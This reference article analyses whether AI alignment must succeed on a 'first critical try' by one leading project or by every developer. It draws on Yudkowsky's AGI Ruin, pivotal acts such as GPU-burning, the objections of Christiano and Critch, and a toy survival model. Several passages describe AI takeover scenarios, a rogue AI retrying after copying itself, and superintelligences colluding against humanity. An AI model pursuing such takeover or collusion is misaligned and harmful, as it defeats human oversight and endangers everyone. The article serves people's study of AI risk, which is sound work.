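# Must one AI project succeed on the first try, or must every developer?

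## Two ways to count the attempts that must succeed

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) defines the term as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended, so alignment comes in degrees. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A company that finds its chatbot is misaligned can usually withdraw the model, retrain it and release a better one. The worry about much more powerful systems is that, after a bad enough fault, nobody would be left to retrain them.

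Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this worry its best-known form in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The essay lists reasons to expect that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the thinking a human can do, will kill everybody. In point 3, Yudkowsky writes that "we need to get alignment right on the 'first critical try'", meaning the first time anyone operates a system at a dangerous level of intelligence. He holds that an unaligned system at that level kills everyone on Earth, and he thinks most of the danger comes from having no second chance.

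A critical try means running an AI system powerful enough that, if it is misaligned, it causes a catastrophe humanity cannot recover from. *AGI Ruin* gives five examples. One is a system with explicit permission to build a nanosystem, meaning molecular-scale machinery, which Yudkowsky expects a hostile AI could use as a weapon. Another is a system that could get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to mix the ingredients for the same machinery. The other three are a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, one that could manipulate the people it communicates with, and one that could improve itself until it could do one of these things. In all five, the try is critical because of what the system can do, so a developer could make a critical try without knowing it.

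Writers on the subject often describe the ability in question as a decisive strategic advantage: an AI system, or a set of them, has one if it could disempower all humans if it tried. Before any system has that advantage, people can survive an AI with bad aims, because its attempt would fail. Afterwards their survival depends on what the system chooses to do. (The line is less sharp than this makes it sound. A takeover attempt has some probability of success, and that probability could creep up over several generations of models, with no obvious moment at which to announce that the critical try has begun.)

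In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some enormous useful task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require provable safety or a system that matches human values exactly, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". The first-try argument therefore applies only to failures that prevent further attempts. An AI disaster that killed a million people would be horrific, but it would not be such a failure, because others could still study what happened and build the next system differently.

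He thinks people with a hundred years and unlimited retries could solve the problem, because they would work out which ideas held up, as people have in other sciences. In his view, people have neither the time nor the retries, and these are separate handicaps, either of which would be frightening alone. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), a later essay about artificial superintelligence, drew the same distinction. The commenter defined a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts, and used an asteroid as an example. If the defenders have time to launch an interceptor, watch it miss and launch another, they face a deadline, but neither launch is a critical try. A shield close to the Earth is a critical try, because nobody can find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives.

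Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered the 2022 list within about a week in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that the first critical try has to work, but denies that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. The accusation seems a little unfair, since Yudkowsky does allow in point 3 for gathering "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, though he is very gloomy in later points about how much of it will carry over. Their disagreement is about how likely the first critical try is to succeed, and it doesn't settle how many such tries there will be.

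*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point reappraisal on the forum LessWrong, makes a different complaint that does affect the count. It accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would kill us if its builders failed to align it, but objects that much of the argument in Yudkowsky's essay depends on vague phrases such as "dangerous level of intelligence." Counting critical tries requires saying where that level begins, and he gives examples of it but no measure.

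### How many failures, and whose success

The phrase "one try" runs together two questions. How many failures can humanity survive? And whose success is enough?

Point 3 covers only how many failures we could survive, which is none if the failure is the kind that kills everyone. It doesn't establish whose success would be enough, because a fatal failure prevents later attempts by killing the people who would have made them, while a success doesn't prevent them by itself. If one company runs a superhuman system and it behaves well, its rivals still have their chips, staff and plans, and they will soon make critical tries of their own unless somebody stops them.

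On the **one-attempt reading**, one leading project must succeed on the first try, and its success or failure decides the outcome for everyone. On the **every-attempt reading**, every developer and deployer must succeed on the first try, and one uncontained catastrophic failure anywhere is enough to lose.

The two readings are like two ways to protect a town of thatched houses where any fire that escapes a hearth will burn down the whole town. On the every-attempt reading, each household must keep its fire in the hearth every night, for as long as people light fires. On the one-attempt reading, only the first household must do this, but it must then ensure that nobody else ever lights a fire or that nobody else's fire can spread.

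Having to succeed on the first try doesn't mean that only one try has to succeed. Anybody who must never suffer a certain kind of accident has to avoid it the first time and every time after that; the first time is special only because nobody has done the thing before. Still, the word "first" leads readers to think of a single attempt. A short forum post, *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, takes it that way, supposing that there will probably be only one system aware of its own situation when the moment comes, and inferring that layered defences are unlikely to help. The claim that a single project is decisive needs a further premise, that the winner's success ends everyone else's attempts. Yudkowsky supplies one with his idea of a pivotal act, a single large action by the first project with a powerful AI that prevents anyone else from building one that destroys the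 world.

Without that premise, his own text suggests that every developer must succeed. Point 3 concerns unaligned operation at a dangerous level of intelligence, which applies to the tenth developer to reach that level as much as to the first. In point 4 of *AGI Ruin* he predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too, and that weaker and weaker actors will follow as computer chips spread and algorithms improve. The 2026 reappraisal disputes this, arguing that training a frontier model is now such a large undertaking that governments could hold off development for more than two years if they were serious about it. One reader replied that point 4 already allows for delay, and that what Yudkowsky denies is that powerful actors can put the problem off for good by holding back. The reply seems right about the text,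 but it doesn't settle how long the delay could be, and a long delay would give people more time to prepare or to find a way to keep the number of developers small.

A single developer can also make several of the attempts. If it trains a stronger system every few months, each one may be a new critical try. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, says roughly that each level of AI capability is a round with some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker systems can change that probability a good deal. He expects a finite number of rounds, ending either in a catastrophe or when humans hand over to AIs that will handle things properly from then on. Another commenter doubts that the rounds would stop at the handover, since the trusted AIs would presumably build successors, and those would build more, with nobody outside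 to correct a mistake.

Even for one developer, it is not obvious which try counts as the first. A third commenter on the same essay suggested three candidates: the whole project of handing safety work over to AIs, the earliest point at which all existing AIs could take over if they conspired, and the superintelligence that the trusted AIs eventually build. A developer could get through one of these and still fail at another.

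On both readings, a given failure may also be contained, meaning that the misaligned or misused system is stopped and the harm repaired before the loss becomes permanent. In the thatched town, the fire brigade does this. Christiano thinks a rapid doom from a single failure is very unlikely in practice. He argues that by the time any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will already have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. If he is right, some systems that would be lethal in today's world might be containable in the world where they are built. Strictly speaking, an attempt was never a critical try if other people could contain its failure, but nobody can tell beforehand which attempts those are, so it is more useful to give containment a probability.

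### A small model of survival

The model below is an illustration made for this reference, not a forecast, and nobody has measured any of the quantities in it. It shows how much the answer depends on which reading is chosen, even when every developer is equally competent.

The first project to reach the dangerous level avoids catastrophe with chance *a*. If it succeeds, it prevents all later attempts with chance *c*. If it does not prevent them, *n* other developers each make an attempt. Each succeeds with chance *q*, and if one fails, the rest of the world contains the failure with chance *d*.

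For one of these other developers to end the series, two things have to go wrong: the developer fails, and nobody contains the failure. The chance of that is (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*), so the chance of getting through that developer's attempt is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). Getting through all *n* of them means multiplying this number by itself *n* times. The whole expression is

survival = *a* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*))ⁿ]

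Now suppose the leader and ten other developers each have a 90 percent chance of success, so *a* = *q* = 0.9 and *n* = 10.

| What happens after the leader succeeds | *c* | *d* | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader prevents every later attempt | 1 | any value | 0.90 |
| Even odds that the leader prevents them; no failure is containable | 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| The others go ahead; no failure is containable | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
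| The others go ahead; the world contains nine failures in ten | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The top row is the one-attempt reading. With *c* = 1, the other developers drop out of the formula, and the chance of survival is the leader's own chance of success. The row with 0.31 is the strictest form of the every-attempt reading, in which all eleven developers must succeed and the chance of survival is 0.9¹¹. Each developer has the same 0.9 chance as the leader in the top row, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.31 comes entirely from the number of attempts. With twenty other developers instead of ten, the figure would be 0.11.

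Containment recovers most of the loss, and better developers would too. If each of the ten others had a 99 percent chance of success and no failure were containable, survival would again be 0.81, because only the product (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) enters the formula. But raising *q* requires all ten developers to improve, including the one that cares least, while a few capable defenders might raise *d* without that developer's help.

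These results rest on three assumptions, and none of them is safe.

The assumption that the leader's own failure is fatal suits a project so far ahead that nobody else could oppose its system. It suits a narrow lead much less well. If the world could contain the leader's failure nine times in ten as well, eleven uncoordinated attempts would give a survival chance of just under 0.90, about the same as a single project that stops all the others but whose own failure would be fatal. So the supposed advantage of a single project depends on how containable its failure would be.

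The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, so that one developer's failure doesn't make another's more or less likely. Real developers borrow each other's methods and may share each other's mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines a version of this problem by comparing seven alignment techniques across seven ways they can fail, to see how much their weaknesses overlap. Shared failure can sometimes improve the odds. If the ten other developers all succeeded or all failed together, with no containment, the chance of survival would rise from 0.31 to 0.81, because they would add one gamble instead of ten. But shared failure would lower *d*, because the AI systems meant to contain a failure might fail for the same reason.

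The chances also stay fixed. In practice they might rise, if each developer learns from the ones before, or fall, if competition tempts developers to cut back on precautions. With *q* and *d* fixed anywhere below 1, the chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts go on. But suppose the first of the other developers has a 10 percent chance of causing an uncontained catastrophe, and that chance halves with every attempt after it. The chance of survival then settles at about 0.73, however many attempts follow. So on the every-attempt reading, long-run survival approaches zero only if the risk per attempt doesn't fall fast enough.

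Setting *a* and *c* separately is also artificial. Yudkowsky argues that no system weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could stop all other projects. If he is right, a leader that aims for a high *c* may have to accept a lower *a*.

Each case below changes one of these quantities or assumptions. For example, publishing a model's weights raises *n*, and limiting the number of projects lowers it.

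## The 2022 argument that one project must stop all the others

Yudkowsky argues for the one-attempt reading in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*. His argument concerns *c*, the survival model's term for the chance that a successful leader prevents every later attempt. He says *c* has to be high, because he thinks everybody dies otherwise, but he doesn't predict that it will be.

### From five rivals to one decisive act

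In point 4, Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to do so. He says that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI, are everywhere. To remove the deadline rather than just delay it, people would have to completely halt both hardware and software progress worldwide.

Yudkowsky had given a similar window in September 2021, in a long written debate about alignment with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was the more hopeful of the two. He estimated that the period when only a few actors had AGI would last three months to two years. That was his best case, and it assumed people had already resolved many other social difficulties.

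In point 5 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that if a careful company gets there first and builds only a system too weak to hurt anyone, the other companies can still build dangerous ones. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He accuses that lab's leaders of openly disdaining talk of AGI safety.

So in point 6 he concludes that the leader must use its AGI for a pivotal act large enough to stop all the others, while "the number of actors with AGI is few or one". A later edition of the essay, published by MIRI, calls this a "pivotal use" and says a project has succeeded at alignment when it has aligned its AGI's performance of some task that large.

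The example he usually gives is "burn all GPUs". In the conversation with Ngo he says how: build self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air, and use them only to melt GPUs. He adds in both places that he does not advocate doing this. Machines hunting for chips all over the world would have to cope with a hugely complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align, and he told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind. He doesn't name it, because it too is outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics will openly consider. GPU-burning is a stand-in, which he calls a "mild overestimate" of the power the real act would take. (This is awkward for anyone assessing the argument, since readers have to take his word that the easier act exists.)

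He also uses the example to test other people's alignment proposals, asking whether each could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because the resulting system either couldn't shut down the GPUs or wouldn't be easy to align if it could.

In point 7, Yudkowsky denies that a weaker system could stop the other projects. A weak pivotal act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be too weak to be dangerous, the act must stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and people must be unable to do the same thing today without AI. He thinks nothing meets all three. He argues that people can't stop the other developers now, because those developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone opposing them. An AI that could stop them would have to do things people couldn't work out for themselves,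 and weakness would no longer make it safe. He mocks milder suggestions, such as having GPT-4 make scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he says would be "cool" but wouldn't stop other developers.

In points 8 and 9, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't get around this by building a system that can perform the pivotal act and nothing worse. He thinks abilities learned for one task carry over to others, so that, for example, whatever a system learns in order to drive red cars will also let it drive blue ones. If so, the builders would have to run a system capable of killing everybody and rely on its design to keep it from doing so, as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on its design to prevent a meltdown.

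I think point 7 moves a little fast, as does any argument that something doesn't exist because nobody has named it. People leave plenty of things undone for lack of time, money or agreement, and a great many AI workers no smarter than people might supply some of what is missing. In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky doesn't rule this out in principle. He imagines aliens who will hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. In that world, he says, building a shallow system that proves theorems by memory and brute search would be a plausible way to reach safety. But he denies that any task this harmless would save the world we live in, a claim that a single good counterexample would refute.

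### What the act does to the count

The four points begin with half a dozen projects able to destroy the world and conclude that only one of them must pass a single test. That conclusion depends entirely on the pivotal act, by which one project stops all the others. Without it, Yudkowsky's remaining premises lead to a particularly grim form of the every-attempt reading, in which every developer must succeed on the first try.

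Suppose the leader does not stop the first five other developers, each has an even chance of success, and nobody can contain a failure. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, about 3 percent. The part of the survival formula that covers the other developers is then close to zero, and the formula reduces to roughly *a* × *c*. Yudkowsky focuses on a single project because he expects so little from the rest.

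The argument is also conditional. He says what the leader must do if anyone is to live, but nothing in the four points suggests that the leader will do it. If a developer succeeds and then goes on selling its product instead of carrying out a pivotal act, the every-attempt reading would still apply.

The winner might do something less drastic, such as sharing its alignment method with everyone else. That would raise *q*, the chance that each later developer succeeds, without stopping any of them. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss this option in points 4 to 7. His remarks about Facebook suggest he would expect some laboratory to ignore the method, and on the strict reading, where every attempt must succeed, one such laboratory is enough for failure.

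People also disagree about how long the other projects must stay stopped. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post about the term, cites the 2015 definition on the explanatory website Arbital, "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The Arbital entry deliberately excludes anything that is only one contribution among many, and the post criticizes people for stretching the term to cover delays of a few years or decades. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using it. For example, if a second project will make the world safe provided humanity survives six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay is enough. He prefers acts that can hold the others off for as long as necessary, and says the ones he has seen Yudkowsky propose can do this.

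An act that holds off every other developer indefinitely sets *c* close to 1. A six-year delay leaves them in the formula, and helps only if they are safer, fewer or easier to contain when they start again. GPU-burning could do either. If the machines melted every chip once and stopped, factories would make more, so the machines would have to keep melting chips for years to keep *c* near 1. That looks more like permanent enforcement than a single act.

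### Who should do the stopping

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had objected to this way of thinking several weeks before Yudkowsky published his list. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he sets out an argument he says he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
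3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first step, and he accepts the second with "the group allows" changed to "the world allows". He rejects the third because a company with an AGI doesn't have to stop the other projects itself. Well before it has an AGI, the company will probably have developed surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

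Critch also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. The company would need staff willing to sabotage or threaten other firms, and he expects such people to work badly with outsiders and eventually to distrust each other. If they ever got a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could shut them down. Departing employees would reveal the plan. The other laboratories would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. In the survival model, this lowers *q* for everyone else and probably *a* for the leader, even if the act never takes place. Critch gives no historical cases to support these predictions, but they are plausible.

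One reader of Critch's post answered that people who talk about pivotal acts are imagining a world much like the present one, where most institutions don't share their worry. Telling them that the United Nations should do the job doesn't help if they can't persuade it to. As the reader put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action by one company is harmful. They disagreed about how persuadable governments are, which seems to me the right place to locate the dispute.

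In June 2022, after *AGI Ruin* came out, Critch returned to the subject in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes Yudkowsky's point 7 and agrees that anything powerful enough to stop every other AGI is also powerful enough to be dangerous. But he draws the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky, that no single actor should attempt something so dangerous and that the world should look for a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out a part.

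Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is far more secure and a network of devices can emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this on everybody, and a process if one group designed the emitters, others built them and various governments installed them in their own territories. Critch doesn't claim that the process will succeed, but he thinks it is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains.

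Yudkowsky replied under Critch's post with hostile questions about who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a vague proposal can easily sound less frightening. Other commenters argued that a system that recognises rogue AI would have to be complicated and would need constant updates, so a rogue AI could probably hack it. They also asked what an emitter based in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China.

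These are good objections to the immune system, but they apply to anyone who tries to stop every other developer. A single company would also have to watch the world's computers and deal with countries that refused. Yudkowsky's reply weakens Critch's claim that a shared process would alarm people less, but it doesn't address his claim that one company's secret plan would make the race worse.

Critch's example also differs from GPU-burning because the emitters fire when a rogue AI appears, so they would let other developers make their attempts and stop the ones that went wrong. In the model, this raises *d*, the chance of containing a failure, more than it raises *c*. The emitters would also protect against a failure by the leader. If the world built such a system, every developer's attempt would still matter, and the leader's would matter no more than anyone else's.

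### Whether any one act has to be decisive

Christiano's objection, which came a couple of weeks after *AGI Ruin*, is broader. He calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI can reduce the danger in several ways without any one of them being decisive. It can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" (presumably spare resources and easy openings) that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. In a comment on Christiano's post, Sam Marks wrote that his own private list of disagreements with Yudkowsky included the same point, that it isn't clear a pivotal act by an aligned AI is the only way to keep people from creating unaligned ones.

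If the leader's research improves the other developers' chances and its demonstrations persuade a few of them to stop, *q* rises and *n* falls in the model, while *c* stays at zero. Whether that would be enough depends on how large the changes are, and Christiano doesn't give their sizes. The section "Using AI to contain AI that goes wrong" covers how much AI could contribute to *d*.

The discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* was about the same disagreement. One commenter argued that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Bensinger answered that people relying on that generalisation would have no warning if AGI were the exception. He thinks AGI destroys the world by default, and he sees no smooth process leading from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate action. The commenter then gave the example of nuclear power plants,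 which engineers make safe with many layers of defence that keep failures from spreading. A heroic firefighting team might occasionally save a plant, but most of the safety comes from elsewhere. I don't think this comparison settles the disagreement, because how well it applies depends on whether a failed AI leaves time for a second layer of defence to work.

Christiano also objects on political grounds. Many of Yudkowsky's examples require an AI laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same advantage would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be and how forcefully governments would respond. He admits that persuading governments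 to restrict computers by ordinary means would be an unusual success historically, but he puts its probability well above Yudkowsky's own estimate of the overall chance of survival. This seems to me the best of the 2022 objections because it works even for somebody who accepts all of Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment. If the GPU-burner will almost certainly kill everyone, then even an improbable treaty is a better option.

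In her *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher generally closer to Yudkowsky's side, traces several of the disagreements to how suddenly each man expects AI to improve. Christiano expects many small advances, with several actors adopting each one before the next arrives, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps and a winner-takes-all contest. If Yudkowsky is right, there may be a period when one project could act and nobody could resist it. That period may never come if Christiano is right, because the other developers would have systems nearly as good. Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the phrase "pivotal act" and prefers "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defence takes. Such a system would still need an aligned AI capable enough to run it.

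### What a larger act costs

Yudkowsky accepts that the size of the act affects the chance of surviving it. He told Ngo that he wanted the least dangerous and most easily aligned thing an AGI could do that would still be powerful enough. Ngo suggested having the AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be worse than building nanosystems, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous for it to think about. So two acts that would stop everyone equally well may differ a good deal in how hard it is to align an AI to carry them out.

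Practice is difficult too. In point 11 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky observes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, if only because people would notice. Christiano doubts that this matters as much as Yudkowsky thinks. He expects developers to train early systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects, with many humans involved at first. He also thinks people could check an AI's proposals, since verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. If so, the leader could attempt a larger act without losing as much safety.

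These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example. There are again ten other developers, each with a 90 percent chance of success. The leader can leave them alone and run a modest system, which it has a 90 percent chance of running safely, or it can try to stop them with a more powerful system, which it has only a 60 percent chance of running safely.

| The leader's plan | *a* | *c* | Survival if no later failure is containable | Survival if the world contains nine later failures in ten |
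|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a modest system and leave the others alone | 0.9 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Attempt an act that stops the others half the time | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Attempt an act that always stops them | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without containment, the act is worth attempting even though it raises the leader's own chance of killing everyone from 10 percent to 40 percent, but with good containment it is a serious mistake. If the act is certain to stop the others, the leader's break-even chance of performing it safely is 31 percent without containment and 81 percent with good containment.

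Critch's worry about racing can also change the answer. In the case where the act works half the time and there is no containment, the chance of survival is 0.40. If the leader's intentions leak, and the resulting race lowers each rival's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 and the leader's from 0.6 to 0.5, the chance of survival falls to 0.28, slightly lower than if the leader had never planned the act.

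The break-even point also shows why someone with Yudkowsky's expectations would accept terrible odds. If the ten other developers each had only an even chance of success and nobody could contain a failure, the chance of survival if they were left alone would be below one in a thousand. A pivotal act with a 1 percent chance of success would be a large improvement. But a developer that wrongly believed this about its rivals could trade a good chance of survival for a poor one, with nobody able to stop it.

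When the odds are that bad, a third option is for every developer, including the leader, to delay the attempt. Yudkowsky had already allowed in point 4 that a complete worldwide halt would lift the deadline, and he later argued for one. Replying to Kosoy's review, he wrote that the field needs a global shutdown because guessing the solution is "impossibly hard" even with some safe practice on weaker systems. He advised humanity to "back off and augment", meaning that people should make themselves more intelligent before anyone tries again.

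## The 2026 argument that civilization has a single shot

On 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky returned to the first-try argument in *Irretrievability*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly smarter than humanity. He uses two lost spacecraft and a lost war to explain what it means for a project to have only one try. The essay doesn't mention the pivotal act, on which he based the 2022 case for a single decisive project.

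### Two spacecraft and the Maginot Line

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio so they could fix such problems, and in November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. About a decade later, NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the fuel lines during eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested the probe on Earth, but not under those conditions.

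Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism is useless once a fault has destroyed it, and that even a careful test differs from the mission. His third example is about what happens after a failure.

In 1929 France began building the Maginot Line, a very expensive chain of forts along most of its borders, with underground supply railways and air conditioning. Yudkowsky thinks the forts would have given France an easy victory in the First World War. French planners deliberately left some gaps because they expected the forested Ardennes to delay an invading army for at least three days and probably a week, while French aircraft attacked it and troops moved into position. Commanders disregarded some war games suggesting that Germany could attack that way. In May 1940 the Germans crossed the forest quickly, with enough air cover to keep French bombers away, and France fell before it could correct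 the mistake by extending the line across the Ardennes.

Yudkowsky then imagines French officials in 1929 who deny that they have only one try. They point out that French soldiers will clash with German soldiers many times, and that France won't fall when its first soldier dies. They say they have experience from the last war and can learn during the invasion, since it will come gradually, one battalion after another. They add that perhaps they can even get Russia to attack Germany.

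Yudkowsky calls the first of these arguments a fallacy of composition, which means inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do. Many parts of a war are survivable, but it doesn't follow that the war is. He compares war to starting a shoe company, where the founders can design a bad shoe and then a better one, but don't get to start the company again if the money runs out. France tried several things, including the forts, military reforms and plans against an invasion, and he writes that these "collectively formed a single shot".

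A commenter who had read some military historians objected to the history, saying that the Maginot Line was meant to push the German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it in one decisive battle. The line did this, but the army lost the battle. The commenter didn't think this ruined the argument, and if anything it helps, because part of the plan worked as its designers intended and France fell anyway.

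Another commenter pointed out that France couldn't respond by building more forts, because forts take years to build and the Germans needed only days. But if an AI takeover unfolded slowly enough, governments might be able to ban the training of new models partway through. This is a fair point about containment. People can survive a gradual threat if they respond faster than it develops, and Yudkowsky's example shows only that they can respond too slowly.

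### Whose shot it is

Whether a project has only one shot depends on who would bear the loss. Yudkowsky says the Mars Observer had one shot for a scientist who had staked part of a career on it, but not for humanity, which survived the loss. France's defeat in 1940 was likewise final for its government, but other countries kept fighting and liberated France four years later. In the terms of the survival model, outsiders contained the failure. A superintelligence that killed everyone would leave no outsiders, so in the AI case civilization as a whole has only one shot.

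This changes the subject of the two readings, because the laboratories, their safety methods and any AIs that check other AIs are now parts of one shot, as the forts and battalions were parts of France's. Civilization survives if one company's system goes wrong and another company's system stops it, but not if five companies succeed and a sixth kills everybody. Failure is final, as in point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, but that doesn't determine how many of the parts have to work.

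A commenter came close to this problem by comparing safe superintelligence to deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth. Several teams could try to deflect the asteroid at once, which would give humanity several shots, but the commenter wrote that the fastest superintelligence project would determine the outcome. That is the one-attempt reading, and it requires the premise that the fastest project also stops the rest. The table compares three ways to combine five projects' chances of success, assuming that the chances are independent and nobody can contain a failure.

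| How the five projects combine | Survival if each has a 50 percent chance | Survival if each has a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough, as with the asteroid | 0.97 | 0.99999 |
| The fastest project decides the outcome | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All five must succeed | 0.03 | 0.59 |

Each row is a single shot for civilization, since nobody gets to try again if it fails. But at 50 percent each, survival ranges from nearly certain to very unlikely. (Another commenter added that even the asteroid case gets worse if one company launches all the missions and a saboteur gets into that company.)

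The most important proposal for arranging the parts better is to have many superintelligences police each other. If one went rogue, the others would stop it to preserve the law-abiding order they live under. Yudkowsky answers that if this "clever scheme" goes wrong, everyone is dead and nobody tries again, so the proposal doesn't refute the claim that there is one shot. He is right, but a proponent can accept that there is only one shot and still think mutual policing improves the odds. Yudkowsky doesn't address this in the main text, where he says openly that he isn't arguing about whether the scheme would work.

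In a footnote, he argues against the hope that several superintelligences would restrain each other, which he compares to a belief that several poisons will neutralize one another. If nobody knows how to align any of them, he expects them to negotiate and arrive close to a Pareto equilibrium, an arrangement in which no party could do better without another doing worse. Sparing the Earth and its sunlight would require all of them to give something up and would benefit none of them, so they would agree not to do it. They would be clever enough to work out a detailed joint plan and divide the gains fairly, and they wouldn't be held back by a humanlike fear of violating the old legal order.

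The argument depends a good deal on its first condition. If some of the superintelligences cared about people, an agreement that destroyed the Earth would make them worse off, and the others would have to offer them something or fight them. How much the ones that cared could get for humanity would depend on how powerful they were. So the footnote is a strong objection to relying on many misaligned systems, but a much weaker one to a world in which most developers succeed and a few fail. Such an agreement is also only one way AIs might coordinate, a danger discussed in the section "Four ways a world with many powerful AIs could be lost".

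### What finality says about the odds

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether every extinction threat is "one-shot". Extinction is always irreversible, so if "one-shot" means only that, it adds nothing to calling AI an extinction risk. Another reader replied that a one-shot problem must also be "firsty", meaning unlike everything people have tried before. On that definition, problems can be one-shot to different degrees, and a lethal attempt can still follow many survivable ones if it differs from them in some crucial way.

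Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made the related objection that having one try doesn't by itself make success unlikely. In every war both sides have one shot, and one of them often wins. Germany also had a single try at getting past the Maginot Line, and its plan worked. Winning a war only requires making fewer mistakes than the enemy. Byrnes thinks the danger comes instead from how much the real situation differs from the safe tests and how hard the task is. He says the essay covers the first but not really the second, though he agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment is hard.

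A reply to Byrnes added that a single contest between two intelligent players pushes the odds towards 50 percent, while a longer match favours the stronger player. For example, a player who wins 30 percent of single games wins only about 16 percent of best-of-five matches. If a hostile AI is the stronger player, humans should prefer one contest to many.

They may not get that choice, because the AI could have several tries where humanity has one. Commenters discussed an AI that attempts a takeover and fails, but has already copied itself somewhere else. One guessed that an AI might get between ten and 1,000 tries. If defenders have a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, they have about a 90 percent chance of stopping all ten and almost no chance of stopping all 1,000. This is the every-attempt reading again, except that the AI now makes the attempts. The commenter who gave the estimate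 was still fairly hopeful, because people who have caught an AI once should find the next attempt easier to deal with. Another feared that a few ridiculous failures would persuade everyone the danger was imaginary while teaching later AIs what to avoid. Byrnes also doubted that a failed takeover would lead to lasting prevention.

### Whether the critics had misread him

In much of his essay, Yudkowsky complains that people at AI companies and in AI safety refuse to understand what he means by one try. He says they attack a claim he never made, that nobody can learn anything from weaker AIs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, collected passages from Christiano, Sam Marks and two other AI safety writers, and said that all four misrepresented the essay's central point to some degree, even where they also had valid criticisms.

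Commenters then argued at length about whether this was fair. One on Habryka's side distinguished learning *anything* from learning *enough*. If Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, Bob doesn't answer her question by saying that selling paintings brings in money. Another commenter went back to the text of *AGI Ruin*, which most of the quoted passages were replies to, and rated Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration ("25% strawman") and the other three passages zero.

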